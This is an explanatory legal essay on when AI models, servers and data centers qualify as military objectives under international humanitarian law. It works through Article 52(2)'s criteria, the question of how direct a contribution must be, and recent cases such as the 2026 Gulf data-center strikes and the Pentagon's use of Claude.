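# When general-purpose AI models and computing centers count as military objectives

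## The legal definition of a military objective and the parts of an AI system

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It lets them attack objects, such as buildings and machines, only if those objects are military objectives. Every other object is a civilian object, and attacking it deliberately is unlawful. Lawyers developed the rule with bridges, barracks and fuel depots in mind. Armed forces now also rely on data centers and on general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks, civilian or military. These models include the large language models behind chatbots.

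A data center might handle payments and account queries for several banks and also run a language model that sorts intercepted phone calls for one side's intelligence staff in a war. May the other side bomb it? Both uses have occurred, though not in the same building as far as is publicly known. After Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, people in the United Arab Emirates could not open their banking apps, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The same analysis says that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands and ran an OpenAI language model there, until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025.

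### The two parts of the test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets two conditions for an object to count as a military objective. First, the object must, through its "nature, location, purpose or use", "make an effective contribution to military action" by the enemy. Second, its "total or partial destruction, capture or neutralization" must give the attacker "a definite military advantage", which the attacker must judge "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Neutralization means putting an object out of use without necessarily destroying it, for example by cutting a data center's power.

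An object that passes only one part of the test stays civilian. *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (Gill, Geiß and colleagues, 2017), the report of an International Law Association study group, describes a view in the literature that a definite military advantage follows "almost automatically" once an object makes an effective contribution. The group rejected that view, although some members would have accepted it for things that are military by nature, such as weapons. It also conceded that few objects pass the effective-contribution part and fail the other. Its only example was the cables and routers of the internet, because traffic takes another path when one of them fails. Since this example comes from computing, it suggests that the advantage requirement will matter more for AI than it usually does for bridges.

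The phrase "circumstances ruling at the time" ties an object's status to the moment of attack. A civilian building becomes a military objective when troops move in, and it becomes civilian again when they leave for good. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* gives an example from the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, when a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. The site had belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guard many years earlier, but it was undeniably civilian by the day of the strike. Data centers can change owners or customers much faster than schools can.

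The law treats every object as either a military objective or a civilian object. People often call the data center in the example "dual-use", which is accurate because it has both military and civilian uses, but the term does not determine its legal status. Article 52(1) of the Protocol does not list civilian objects but defines them as all objects that are not military objectives. Just Security's July 2026 primer, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, points out that words used in public argument, such as "critical" and "essential", have no legal effect at this stage. A data center that runs a country's payment system has the same status under Article 52 as one that hosts video games, although a few kinds of object, among them medical facilities and drinking-water works, have additional special protection. The share of civilian customers does not decide status either. If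 the intelligence staff's model makes an effective contribution and stopping it would bring a definite advantage, the bank customers do not make the building civilian, however many there are.

Incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects becomes relevant only once the target qualifies as a military objective, because attacking a civilian object is already unlawful. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker must not strike a military objective if the expected incidental harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under the rule of precautions in attack, the attacker must take all feasible steps to verify the target and to avoid or minimize that harm.

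### Whom the definition binds, and when

The Protocol is a treaty, so it binds only the states that joined it. Russia and Ukraine did, so Article 52(2) applies directly to their war, including the 2026 strikes on supercomputers of the Russian technology company Yandex. *Sources, scope and application of the law on legitimate targets* lists Iran, Israel and the United States among the states that have not joined. The definition applies to them as customary law, the rules that come from what states generally do and accept as legally required.

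The fullest attempt to write those rules down is a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization with a special role under the Geneva Conventions. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) prints the study's list of rules. Rule 8 repeats the Article 52(2) definition almost word for word, and the study applies it both to wars between states and to conflicts that involve armed groups. Customary rules bind every state, whether or not it has ratified the treaty, and *Definition of military objectives*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, makes this point about the definition specifically.

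The United States has adopted the wording of this definition, so it matters little here that Washington objected to the ICRC study's method and declined to accept its conclusions without further analysis. *Military objectives*, a page in CCDCOE's online guide to the law of cyber operations, records that in 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, recited the definition among the targeting rules that the United States regards as customary. (CCDCOE is a cyber defense center in Estonia with ties to NATO.) The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual gives the same definition. Israel has argued about what the word "object" covers, which is a dispute over the rule's meaning and not over whether it applies.

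Gill and colleagues' study group saw no reason to think that states outside the Protocol have more freedom than its members, a conclusion that Just Security's July primer quotes with approval. States that agree on the wording of the definition can still disagree about what it covers. The United States, unlike most other states, counts some war-sustaining objects as military objectives. War-sustaining objects help an enemy pay for or keep up its war effort without serving its forces directly.

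These rules apply only in an armed conflict. Whether one exists depends on the facts, so IHL governs hostilities between two states even if neither government uses the word "war". By that standard, Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain began an armed conflict with each of them. If a state blew up a rival's data center in peacetime, lawyers would first ask whether the Charter of the United Nations allowed it to use force at all. That question is separate from IHL, which binds the aggressor and the victim to the same targeting rules. A state fighting in lawful self-defense therefore gets no wider choice of targets, and an attack on a military objective does not violate IHL just because the attacker started the war illegally.

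The rule also depends on the meaning of "attack". Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A drone strike on a server hall clearly qualifies, but governments have taken different positions on operations through a network. Germany wrote in 2021 that harmful effects on information systems, or on the information they store, can amount to an attack without any physical damage, but that merely breaking into a network and copying data does not. On Germany's reading, a spy who copies an enemy's AI model has not attacked it. Switzerland, in the same year, committed itself only to counting operations reasonably expected to cause injury or physical damage, directly or indirectly, and called the rest unsettled. Article 48 may also cover operations that are not attacks, because it requires the parties to direct their "operations",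 a wider term, only against military objectives. However, not all lawyers accept that this wider rule has become customary law, which is what binds states outside the Protocol.

### What an AI system consists of

Anyone applying either part of the test must first say which object they are testing. *Targeting Dual-Use Structures*, from the Lieber Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, makes this point about ordinary buildings. The step is less obvious with AI because people use "the AI" to mean at least five different things.

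The bottom layer is the site, a building or campus with cooling equipment, backup generators, fiber-optic lines and a high-capacity connection to the electricity grid. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes such sites as difficult to hide and extremely costly to secure against physical attack. The power station that supplies the site, which may be far away and belong to someone else, is a separate object and needs its own assessment. If the station is nuclear, Article 56 of the Protocol prohibits any attack that may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses, even where the station is a military objective. The exception applies only if the station supplies power in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A comparable rule covers a data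 center next to the reactor. States that are not party to the Protocol have only the looser customary duty to take particular care.

The site houses servers, which are computers in racks. A server used for AI typically holds several specialized chips that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Workers can unplug a server and truck it elsewhere, but the most advanced chips are expensive and replacing them may take a long time.

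The model itself is mostly a file of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. There are often hundreds of billions of them. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with access to the file can make an exact copy that works as well as the original.

A model's weights are stored in a file, which cannot answer questions until someone loads it into the chips' memory and connects it to software that accepts requests, checks who is asking and sends back replies. The resulting service lasts only as long as the machines keep running it. With another copy of the weights and enough spare chips, engineers can start the same service in another city.

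The last part is the company, or more often several companies. In the Unit 8200 case, the model came from OpenAI and the cloud from Microsoft. Different firms may develop the model, own the servers and own the land, and a military customer may have a contract with only one of them.

One of the hardware's two jobs is training, which produces or updates a model. Software runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model, measures how far each prediction is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. For a large model this takes a training cluster, a large group of linked AI chips. The chips have to exchange results at almost every step, so engineers usually pack them close together on very fast connections, and a fault in one part can hold up the rest. Engineers save the weights at intervals so that they don't lose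 the whole run in a crash.

Inference is running the finished model to get answers. The weights stay fixed, and the model responds to each request by producing its output piece by piece. One request needs a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, and requests do not depend on each other, so a company can spread inference over many sites. Much of the same hardware can do both training and inference, so an observer outside a data center, or one using satellite images, cannot easily tell which is happening inside.

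Most users of this hardware rent it from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which groups its data centers into regions, each covering a geographic area. A region normally contains several availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centers and its own power and network connections. The provider places the zones far enough apart that one fire or flood should not stop two of them, but close enough that data can pass between them in a few thousandths of a second. A bank that wants its app to survive an accident keeps copies running in two or three zones. The bank chooses the region, and perhaps the zones, but it does not normally learn which building or server holds its data.

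A military customer usually shares a server with other customers. Software can divide one physical machine into several virtual ones, each of which looks to its customer like a private computer. A shared AI service can also mix customers on a single chip, in which case there is no separate military server. The provider loads one copy of the weights and groups incoming requests into batches, so a chip may process a bank customer's question and a military analyst's intercepted call in the same fraction of a second.

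Providers can also reserve machines or whole buildings for one customer, and armed forces often want this. According to Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes, the United States requires its cloud contractors to keep government data inside the country or on Defense Department premises unless an authorized official agrees otherwise. It is therefore technically possible to keep military and civilian work apart, but the two commonly share data centers, which UNIDIR treats as a normal feature of armed forces' reliance on commercial clouds.

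The site, power equipment, chips and drives are objects under any reading of Article 52(2), because they have a physical location and an attacker can break them. The company is a legal person, not an object. Its staff come under the rules that protect civilians, and each of its buildings has to meet the test for a military objective separately. A running service is something that machines do, and an attacker can stop it only by reaching the hardware, software or connections that keep it going. The weights are stored on a drive, which is an object, but states disagree on whether the data itself is an "object" in the legal sense.

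## Nature, location, purpose and use applied to AI

Under the first part of the Article 52(2) test, an object can contribute to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and any one of these is enough. The four categories overlap, and lawyers sometimes classify the same object differently, but the choice affects what an attacker has to know. An attacker who relies on an object's nature needs to know only what the object is. One who relies on its use must know what the enemy is doing with it now, and one who relies on its purpose needs evidence of what the enemy will do with it later. AI hardware looks much the same whoever is renting it, so an attacker may know exactly what a building contains without knowing who is using it.

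### Nature

The Government of Canada's *Chapter 4*, an official text on objects in war, describes objects that are military by nature as "fundamentally military in character" and gives weapons, vehicles and bases as examples. A howitzer in storage qualifies even if nobody has fired it for years. France applied the idea to computers in a 2019 position that CCDCOE reprints, giving as examples the armed forces' own workstations and their command and surveillance networks.

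A general-purpose model does not fit this description. The same weights can summarize a novel for a student and a captured document for an intelligence officer, and nothing in them is specific to fighting. A commercial cluster does not fit it either, because its chips would do the same calculations for a drug company. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, take a broad view of what armed forces may attack, but they write in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that a data center's structure and support systems are unlikely to be military by nature unless they form an integral part of military infrastructure.

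US military doctrine allows a wider reading, under which "nature" can also cover things whose intrinsic character makes them suitable for military use. A powerful AI chip might then qualify. But so would a four-wheel-drive truck or a warehouse, and the criterion would no longer separate military equipment from everything else an army might find useful.

Versions of a model that only governments can buy are harder to classify. One example is Anthropic's Claude Gov, which a March 2026 Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics described as a favorite among defense staff for its ease of use. A government customer may be a tax office or health ministry rather than the armed forces. If a version differs from the public one only in who may log in and what documents it will handle, it is an office tool, and the case for attacking it has to rest on its use. A version retrained to pick out air-defense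 radars in satellite images, and available only to the armed forces, would be more like a gunsight, although states disagree on whether software can be an "object" at all. The servers are easier to classify, because those that belong to the armed forces and do only their work are military equipment, whichever model they run.

Portable data centers can also be military objectives by nature. Amazon makes self-contained modules that the US Defense Department can send to places with little infrastructure, according to Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes. The Intercept reported in March 2026 that Google sells small units for use near bases or battlefields. Once an army takes such a unit into service, the unit is military equipment, just as a field radio is, even while switched off. But the criterion applies to the individual unit, not to the product line, so an identical container that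 runs a mining company's scheduling software is civilian.

Some large commercial data centers serve only the armed forces. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Defense Department, with data centers in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, and The Intercept found that Amazon and Oracle have similar arrangements. *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka* (Schmitt, 2024) describes a workshop where military lawyers and academics analyzed a war between two invented states, one of which had a civilian airport with a terminal that only its army used. The group classified the terminal as military by nature because its sole purpose was to support the armed forces, even though nothing suggested that it was built differently from the terminal next door. By the same reasoning, a hall of ordinary servers is military by nature if it works only for the armed forces.

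A Defense Department reservation is strong evidence that a data center has a military function, but an attacker cannot treat it as proof. In their Just Security analysis, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt say that a data center makes no effective contribution if it only stores personnel records of civilian employees who have nothing to do with military capabilities. Their example is the park rangers of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who are on the Defense Department's payroll.

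### Location

Location covers places that matter to the fighting because of where they are, even if nobody is using them at the time. *Purposes and Basic Principles of the Law of War*, a US Army course text, gives the examples of a narrow mountain pass that an enemy formation must go through, a bridge on the enemy's main supply route, and a road junction that the enemy's reserves will need.

The location criterion rarely matters for computing, because what a server computes does not depend on where it is. A data center could meet the criterion if it blocked the only road into a town, but so would any other large building on the same site. Alcala and Nasu, in their Lieber Institute article, make an exception for a data center on a site that already has military significance, such as a base. Even there, nature or use is usually the stronger argument, since a data center on a base will normally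 be military equipment or in military use.

Distance matters to AI because data takes time to travel. According to Just Security, this delay, called latency, leads armed forces to place computing close to where they need it, or directly on the weapon or sensor. A data center near the front is therefore more useful to an army than one on another continent, but only because it can return answers faster, and it contributes nothing until the army uses it. Proximity is a reason to suspect military use but does not establish it. Klonowska and Schmitt found no public information confirming military use of the Amazon sites in the Gulf.

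In its 2019 position, France includes under "location" the places from which someone carries out cyberattacks, which most lawyers would classify as "use". Either way, a rented server contributes to military action if military hackers launch their operations from it.

### Use

An object's use is its present function. The US Army course text gives the example of an enemy headquarters in a school. Neither the owner's identity nor the site's main business makes a difference. The Asser Institute's *Attacks against prohibited targets* cites the Vemork plant in Norway, which produced hydrogen for fertilizer. The plant became a military objective because the process also produced heavy water, which Germany wanted for its nuclear research in the Second World War.

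Military use does not have to be continuous. In the airport exercise, Schmitt concludes that buildings the army uses regularly remain military objectives between uses. This matters for AI work, which comes in bursts. A server that sorts drone footage every night remains a military objective during the day, but it becomes civilian once the army permanently moves the work elsewhere.

Several current uses of a data center clearly count as military use. Klonowska and Schmitt name storing and processing military intelligence, supporting operational planning, and running military AI applications. Alcala and Nasu add computing for AI-assisted logistics, target identification and prediction of battlefield events. None of these uses requires the data center to control a weapon. In each case the work takes place in the data center itself, so a contract between a company and an army is not in itself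 a use.

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability shows why a military contract must be distinguished from military use. Under this contract, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle provide the Defense Department with cloud computing, including for classified work. If the contract itself counted as military use, nearly every data center the four companies own would contribute to American military action, including those that stream films in countries with no American troops. Iran's Tasnim news agency came close to this view on March 11, 2026, when it listed dozens of sites in the region belonging to Microsoft, Google and others as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The Just Security article rejects this view, arguing that the contract does not matter and that the object under attack must itself serve the military. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, told The Intercept that a center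 supporting the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability is targetable. His statement is compatible with the article if "supporting" means doing the work, not merely belonging to a company that has promised to do it.

It is often hard to find out where military computing is done. Microsoft's reserved regions are easy to connect to the armed forces, but Google says that the Pentagon uses both Google's general public cloud and separate networks with no link to the internet, depending on how sensitive the data is. An outsider who knows about the contract therefore cannot tell whether a given Google building holds Air Force research, civilian data or both.

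Claude is the best-documented case of a general-purpose model in American military use. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026), Anthropic and the Defense Department reached an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In February 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude was the first model on classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The Transport Topics report from early March says that Claude had until recently been the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, which implies that at least one rival had gained access by then.

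By that time Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute: Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted that its contract allowed "any lawful use". On March 4 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which was to stop the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a narrower reading from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the label applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts.

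In March 2026, the US military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, although the Pentagon had formally rejected Anthropic as a supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to keep the model in military systems for up to six months. Just Security cites reports that US forces were still using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the war, and The Intercept refers to reports that Claude sped up American airstrikes in Iran. Anyone choosing targets by looking at which companies the Pentagon favored would have ruled out machines that the military was using. The six months would have ended around the start of September, so an attacker could not have relied on the March reports in the autumn either.

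Other models can replace Claude, so a model's name is a poor guide to what an army is using. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all dropped their earlier bans on military use of their models, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group. Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, told reporters that it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes defense staff preparing to move to a replacement, a change expected to be hardest for heavy users who had built their own workflows around Claude. Such a switch could move military work from one company's servers to another's within weeks, which would change the status of both sets of servers as military objectives.

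### Purpose

In Article 52(2), an object's "purpose" is its intended future use, rather than the everyday sense of what its designer meant it for. The US Army course text gives the example of civilian buses on their way to the front to carry enemy soldiers. The manufacturer built them for ordinary passengers, but their intended use is now military, so an attacker need not wait until the soldiers have boarded.

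The purpose criterion is tempting to apply to AI because much of the worry about AI concerns what it could do. Suppose a company in an enemy country launches a model that can plan an air campaign as well as a trained staff can. The enemy's air force has not used it. An attacker might argue that the servers running the model are a military objective by purpose, because the air force could use them to plan strikes.

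Alcala and Nasu come closest to this position in the Lieber Institute article. They argue that states have long regarded oil refineries and other infrastructure as legitimate targets because of "their design intent or latent military potential". They apply this to data centers, writing that servers whose capabilities suit a military interest could qualify as military objectives before any army uses them. For instance, computers with exceptional processing power might offer the enemy an alternative source of computing for battlefield simulations. They add that no data center is targetable just because it belongs to a category, that the commander must assess the facts in good faith, and that destroying a valuable machine may bring no definite advantage if the enemy has several alternatives.

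Alcala and Nasu's examples give only limited support to the idea that potential is enough. An army at war burns fuel every day, so an attacker can predict with some confidence that part of a refinery's output will go to the army. Nobody can make the same prediction about every data center with fast enough chips. For computing, they cite El Capitan, a US government supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that supports simulations for the country's nuclear weapons program. Because El Capitan already does defense work, it is an example of present use and provides little basis for judging a civilian machine of the same speed.

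The larger problem with reading "purpose" as capability is that it would cover almost everything. A model is general-purpose because it can do many things that nobody planned for. A model that can route delivery vans can also route supply convoys, and one that can translate a menu can translate an intercepted message. Every competent model would qualify, and so would the laptops and phones that run smaller ones. Schools would qualify too, since any school can house troops. Almost nothing would remain in the class of civilian objects, which Article 52 exists to protect. The reading would also make the word "use" superfluous, because anything an army uses for a task is capable of that task.

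A defender of the capability reading could reply that the second part of the test prevents this, because the advantage of destroying a model must be definite, and it is only speculative if the model's military use is speculative. That is true, but relying on the second part alone makes the first redundant, and the law requires an object to pass both. It also relies heavily on the attacker's self-restraint, because someone who has already decided that a possible use is a contribution will easily conclude that preventing that use is an advantage.

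Capability is still evidence of purpose. An object that cannot be used militarily has no military purpose, and when an enemy has a pressing need and few alternatives, an object's ability to meet that need can make military use very likely. The US Law of War Manual gives the example of runways at a civilian airport, which the enemy may need at once if its military runways become unusable. Similarly, a small country might have only one cluster able to serve a large model to its whole army. If the army had just lost its own machines, an attacker would have good reason to expect it to turn to that cluster. However, a fighter can land on a long enough civilian runway the same day, while an army that takes over a commercial cluster must first connect it to secure networks and install its software. An attacker can look for signs of those preparations.

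How certain must the future use be? The published formulas differ:

- The US manual speaks of "intended or possible" use.
- France's 2019 position refers to "foreseeable" use.
- Schmitt's workshop report treats the airport as a military objective by purpose if intelligence indicates a "high likelihood" that the army will use it.
- The Asser Institute asks for a "well-founded belief" about the enemy's intention and says that mere suspicion is not enough.
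- Just Security's authors, one of whom also directed the workshop, set the bar highest and ask whether the armed forces would "almost certainly" use the data center.

The differences matter most when the evidence is thin. Suppose an attacker learns that the enemy's defense ministry has asked a cloud company what it would charge to run targeting software. Military use of the company's servers is then possible and arguably foreseeable, but not highly likely, because ministries ask for many quotations and accept few. If the ministry then signs an order for two named data halls, with work to start on Monday, those halls meet all the formulas. The American wording, read literally, would allow an attack after the first inquiry. But the same manual requires an advantage that is "concrete and perceptible" and not hypothetical, so the practical gap between the United States and the others is narrower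 than the word "possible" suggests.

A contract cannot establish use, but it can be relevant to purpose. Alcala and Nasu think that a contract providing for military use of the equipment can be a sufficient indicator of what the enemy intends. That is plausible for an order that identifies the machines and the date. A framework agreement such as the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability is much weaker evidence about any one building, because the armed forces may place their orders elsewhere or never place them.

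### Four systems compared

A country at war might have four AI systems of similar ability. The first is a public chatbot. The second is a government version of the same model, which the armed forces use on a classified network to sort intelligence. The third is a cluster that the army owns and runs. The fourth is a company's cluster that forecasts weather and serves business customers. Its operating license allows the government to requisition it in an emergency. The table shows how the four criteria apply to the servers behind each system.

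| System | Nature | Location | Use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | No | No | No, unless the armed forces come to rely on it for military work | No, because ability alone is not intention |
| Government version on a classified network | Yes, if the servers work only for the armed forces | No | Yes | Not needed, because present use is enough |
| Army's own cluster | Yes | Only if the ground itself matters | Yes, when it does military work | Not needed, because nature is enough |
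| Civilian cluster with a requisition clause | No | No | Not until military work begins | Depends on evidence that the government will requisition it |

Some soldiers will also use the public chatbot. A corporal who asks it to improve a letter home does not turn its servers into a target. But if a brigade staff lost its own systems and started feeding the chatbot intercepted messages every night, the servers answering those requests would be in military use, and public access to the chatbot would not protect them. The company might not know how the staff was using it. The Intercept has reported that Google executives worried about being unable to tell how Israel's military was using their cloud services.

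The second and third systems differ mainly in what the attacker must find out. An army's own cluster remains military equipment while idle, as the howitzer does. If the government version runs on rented machines shared with other customers, the attacker must show that military work is taking place there.

The requisition clause is the hardest case, and real governments have comparable powers. Chinese law requires domestic companies to cooperate with state security organs on request, according to the Belfer Center. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government direct private companies to serve national defense needs. During the 2026 dispute, US military officials warned Anthropic that they might invoke the act to loosen Claude's safeguards for military use, the Mississippi Free Press reported. *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, by the commentator Peter Wildeford, describes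 this as a threat to legally compel the company to comply.

A power of this kind gives the cluster a military purpose only if the government has decided to use the power on it. States can commandeer trucks, ships and hotels in wartime, and if the power alone were enough, all of these would become targets on the first day of any war. The outbreak of war makes such a decision more likely but does not show that the government has made one. A cabinet decision naming the cluster would satisfy the workshop's "high likelihood" standard, provided the attacker knows of the decision and has no reason to think the government will reverse it. Under the stricter standard of near certainty, the attacker might have to wait until the government has served the order, or until army engineers arrive to connect the cluster to their network. If the government withdraws the order before any military work begins,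 the cluster loses its military purpose and is a civilian object again.

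## How close the contribution to military action must be

An army's use of a data center meets the first part of the Article 52(2) test only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action". In a country at war, nearly every business contributes something. A bakery feeds soldiers, a bank holds their savings, and a software company pays taxes that help buy artillery shells. Lawyers disagree about how direct a contribution must be to count. General-purpose models make the disagreement more pressing because one model can do anything from identifying enemy tanks to calculating soldiers' wages.

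### Direct, proximate or only real

The US Defense Department takes the widest view. Under its Law of War Manual, the contribution "need not be 'direct' or 'proximate'". Harvard University's manual on air and missile warfare calls for a contribution that is "actual and discernible, not merely hypothetical or speculative". Klonowska and Schmitt quote both texts in their Just Security analysis of the Gulf strikes. Gill and colleagues in the International Law Association's study group took a stricter view, writing that the treaty requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting".

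These formulas apply different tests. The Harvard phrase concerns how certain the contribution is, while the study group's concerns how many steps lie between the object and the fighting. Tax revenue makes a certain but distant contribution, because the money reaches the treasury but must pass through a budget, a purchasing decision and a factory before it becomes a shell. An experiment that might produce better armor has a subject close to the fighting, but its contribution is uncertain because the armor may never exist.

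Most of the Harvard experts considered the connection between export revenue and military action "too remote", according to Hathaway, Khan and Revkin's *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, a 2025 article in the Yale Law Journal. The Harvard group therefore also limited how distant a contribution could be. The Harvard phrase that lawyers quote does not mention this limit, so taken alone it would count the taxes as a contribution to military action.

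The meaning of "military action" matters as much as the adjectives. The US manual equates it with "the general prosecution of the war", and another Just Security article repeats that definition. Under it, a finance ministry that sells war bonds takes part in military action. Just Security's July primer, written by a member of the study group, defines the term more narrowly as the war-fighting and war-supporting activity of the enemy's forces, including their logistics and equipment. That definition covers a train carrying ammunition but not the sale of war bonds.

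Much of the argument over the word "direct" comes from these different definitions. Like the Pentagon, the primer does not require a contribution to be direct, but it rejects attacks on sources of revenue. Hathaway and colleagues require a direct connection to the enemy's war-fighting capability, yet they treat arms factories and the fuel supply for military vehicles as accepted targets. Gill and colleagues, who use the word "proximate", allow attacks on fuel plants, bridges and even the electrical grid if the particular object contributes effectively to military action. All of them would allow an attack on a refinery that supplies fuel to the enemy's military vehicles. The United States differs mainly in that it would also count the refinery's profits as a contribution.

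Article 52(2) does not contain the word "direct", although the proportionality rule in Article 51 refers to a "concrete and direct" military advantage. This supports the American reading, because negotiators who wanted to require a direct contribution could have used the same word. In a 2003 report, the ICRC took the opposite view of the negotiations, writing that the drafters "wanted to exclude indirect contributions" because the limit to military targets would otherwise be too easy to undermine. Hathaway and colleagues also cite an ICRC remark that the advantage should be "substantial and relatively immediate", but that remark explains the proportionality rule, so it gives their reading of Article 52(2) less support.

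### Weapons, supplies and money

Lawyers distinguish war-sustaining objects from two kinds that are closer to the fighting. War-fighting objects, such as missile batteries and command posts, take part in combat or control it. War-supporting objects, such as ammunition plants and military fuel depots, equip and supply the forces. States generally accept attacks on arms plants and military fuel, so the dispute is mostly about war-sustaining objects that bring in money.

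The wider American view depends on a change of wording. In the Military Commissions Act of 2009, Congress referred to objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", while the treaty refers to "military action". Capability is broader than action because it can include the ability to pay for what armed forces do.

The idea predates the act. In 1980, a US Air Force handbook permitted attacks on economic targets that gave "only indirect support to enemy operations", provided the support was effective and the attacker could foresee a definite military advantage. The US Navy adopted a similar rule in 1989. The United States applied the idea on a large scale against ISIS, the armed group that seized much of northern Iraq and eastern Syria in 2014 and sold oil to finance itself. The US-led coalition attacked wells, refineries and tanker trucks. In December 2016,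 it publicized a strike that destroyed 168 trucks in central Syria, citing the group's revenue as the reason.

The coalition also attacked cash, hitting at least 36 financial targets in Operation Point Blank between January 2016 and September 2017, most of them in Mosul. One of the first was the Zuhoor Bank, which ISIS had taken over, though local people said civilians still used it. The strike killed a man who lived near the bank and injured at least seven other people. A strike in April 2016 hit a cash store worth about $150 million. An attack on cash in a vault is easier to justify than one on an oil well's future earnings. Banknotes that an armed group is about to hand to its fighters or to an arms dealer are close to being military supplies, and burning them removes them for good.

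Few other states have written the American view into their own rules. Ecuador did so in a 1989 naval manual, and New Zealand removed a similar passage from its manual in 2017. But French, British and Russian leaders justified strikes on ISIS oil by pointing to the money it earned. The Just Security article that reproduces the US definition calls the war-sustaining idea "controversial, although gaining in acceptance".

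Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil has brought the revenue argument into a war between two parties to the Protocol. Adamski, Kyrychenko and colleagues, in *International Humanitarian Law in Focus* (2025), defend strikes that cut Russia's refining capacity by an estimated 10 to 17 percent. Three of the four work for the Public International Law & Policy Group, which has a program on Ukraine. All four rely partly on the fuel that refineries supply to the Russian army and partly on the export income that pays for the war. If a refinery supplies the army, the fuel argument is sufficient without the income. The case for attacking an export terminal that loads crude oil for foreign buyers depends mostly on income.

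Most states and scholars reject attacking an object only because its income funds the enemy's war, as did the expert groups that drafted manuals on war at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. When the United States pressed its NATO allies in Afghanistan to attack poppy production because drug profits paid for the insurgency, several objected that their soldiers could face lawsuits at home.

Supporters of the American view often cite the American Civil War. According to a well-known treatise on the Protocols, the test would have allowed the Union to burn the Confederacy's raw cotton, because cotton was the chief export and so the ultimate source of Confederate weapons. But the war is a weak precedent for interpreting a treaty that states wrote in 1977 to protect civilians better. The Lieber Code, which governed the Union armies, permitted the destruction of all kinds of property and even the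 starvation of civilians.

Ryan Goodman, a law professor who defended the American view while serving as special counsel at the Defense Department, has a stronger argument. He points to considerable state practice and says that the second part of the test keeps the category small. Destroying a source of income brings a definite military advantage only if the enemy cannot easily replace the money and the attacker can confidently trace it to military action, which would exclude most taxpayers.

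Critics reply that the reasoning has no natural limit, because almost all economic activity adds to the tax base. They also doubt that anyone can trace the income to a weapon. In the primer's account, markets, national budgets and procurement decisions all come between the two. An attacker who destroys an oil terminal cannot say which shells the enemy will go without, and a government short of money may cut pensions instead of military spending. Goodman's condition is easiest to meet against an armed group that depends on one commodity and spends most of the income from it on fighting, and much harder to meet against a state that can borrow or raise another tax.

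### American practice in Iraq and Syria

Hathaway and colleagues see the argument over money as part of a longer process in which armed forces have treated more and more civilian infrastructure as legitimate targets. The earliest discussion of "dual use" in targeting that they found is in a 1990 article by W. Hays Parks, a legal adviser to the US Army. In 1991 the US-led coalition bombed Iraq's bridges and power system. In 1999 NATO attacked Yugoslav petrochemical and fertilizer factories, arguing that they served both military and civilian purposes. Banks and cash stores became targets after 2014. Hathaway and colleagues call this a "ratchet effect", in which each war's expansion becomes a precedent for the next. They do not think this expansion has changed customary law, because only a handful of states endorse it.

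Their main evidence comes from the campaign against ISIS. They built a dataset of 32,376 targets from press releases issued between October 2014 and the end of 2018, and sorted the targets into one purely military category and fourteen dual-use ones, such as oil, banking, manufacturing and housing. Military personnel, equipment and facilities were the most frequent targets. Vehicles that the releases did not identify as military appeared more than 3,000 times. Schools, medical facilities and religious sites did not appear, although reporting on the ground showed that coalition strikes had hit them.

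The press releases usually named only the military use of a target. Khan, an investigative reporter, sued the Defense Department and obtained more than 1,300 internal assessments of reported civilian casualties, which give more detail. In April 2017, for example, the coalition struck what it took to be a weapons factory near Tal Afar in Iraq. The coalition knew that the building had once been a wheat mill. A source later said that ISIS also used the building to distribute rations to civilians.

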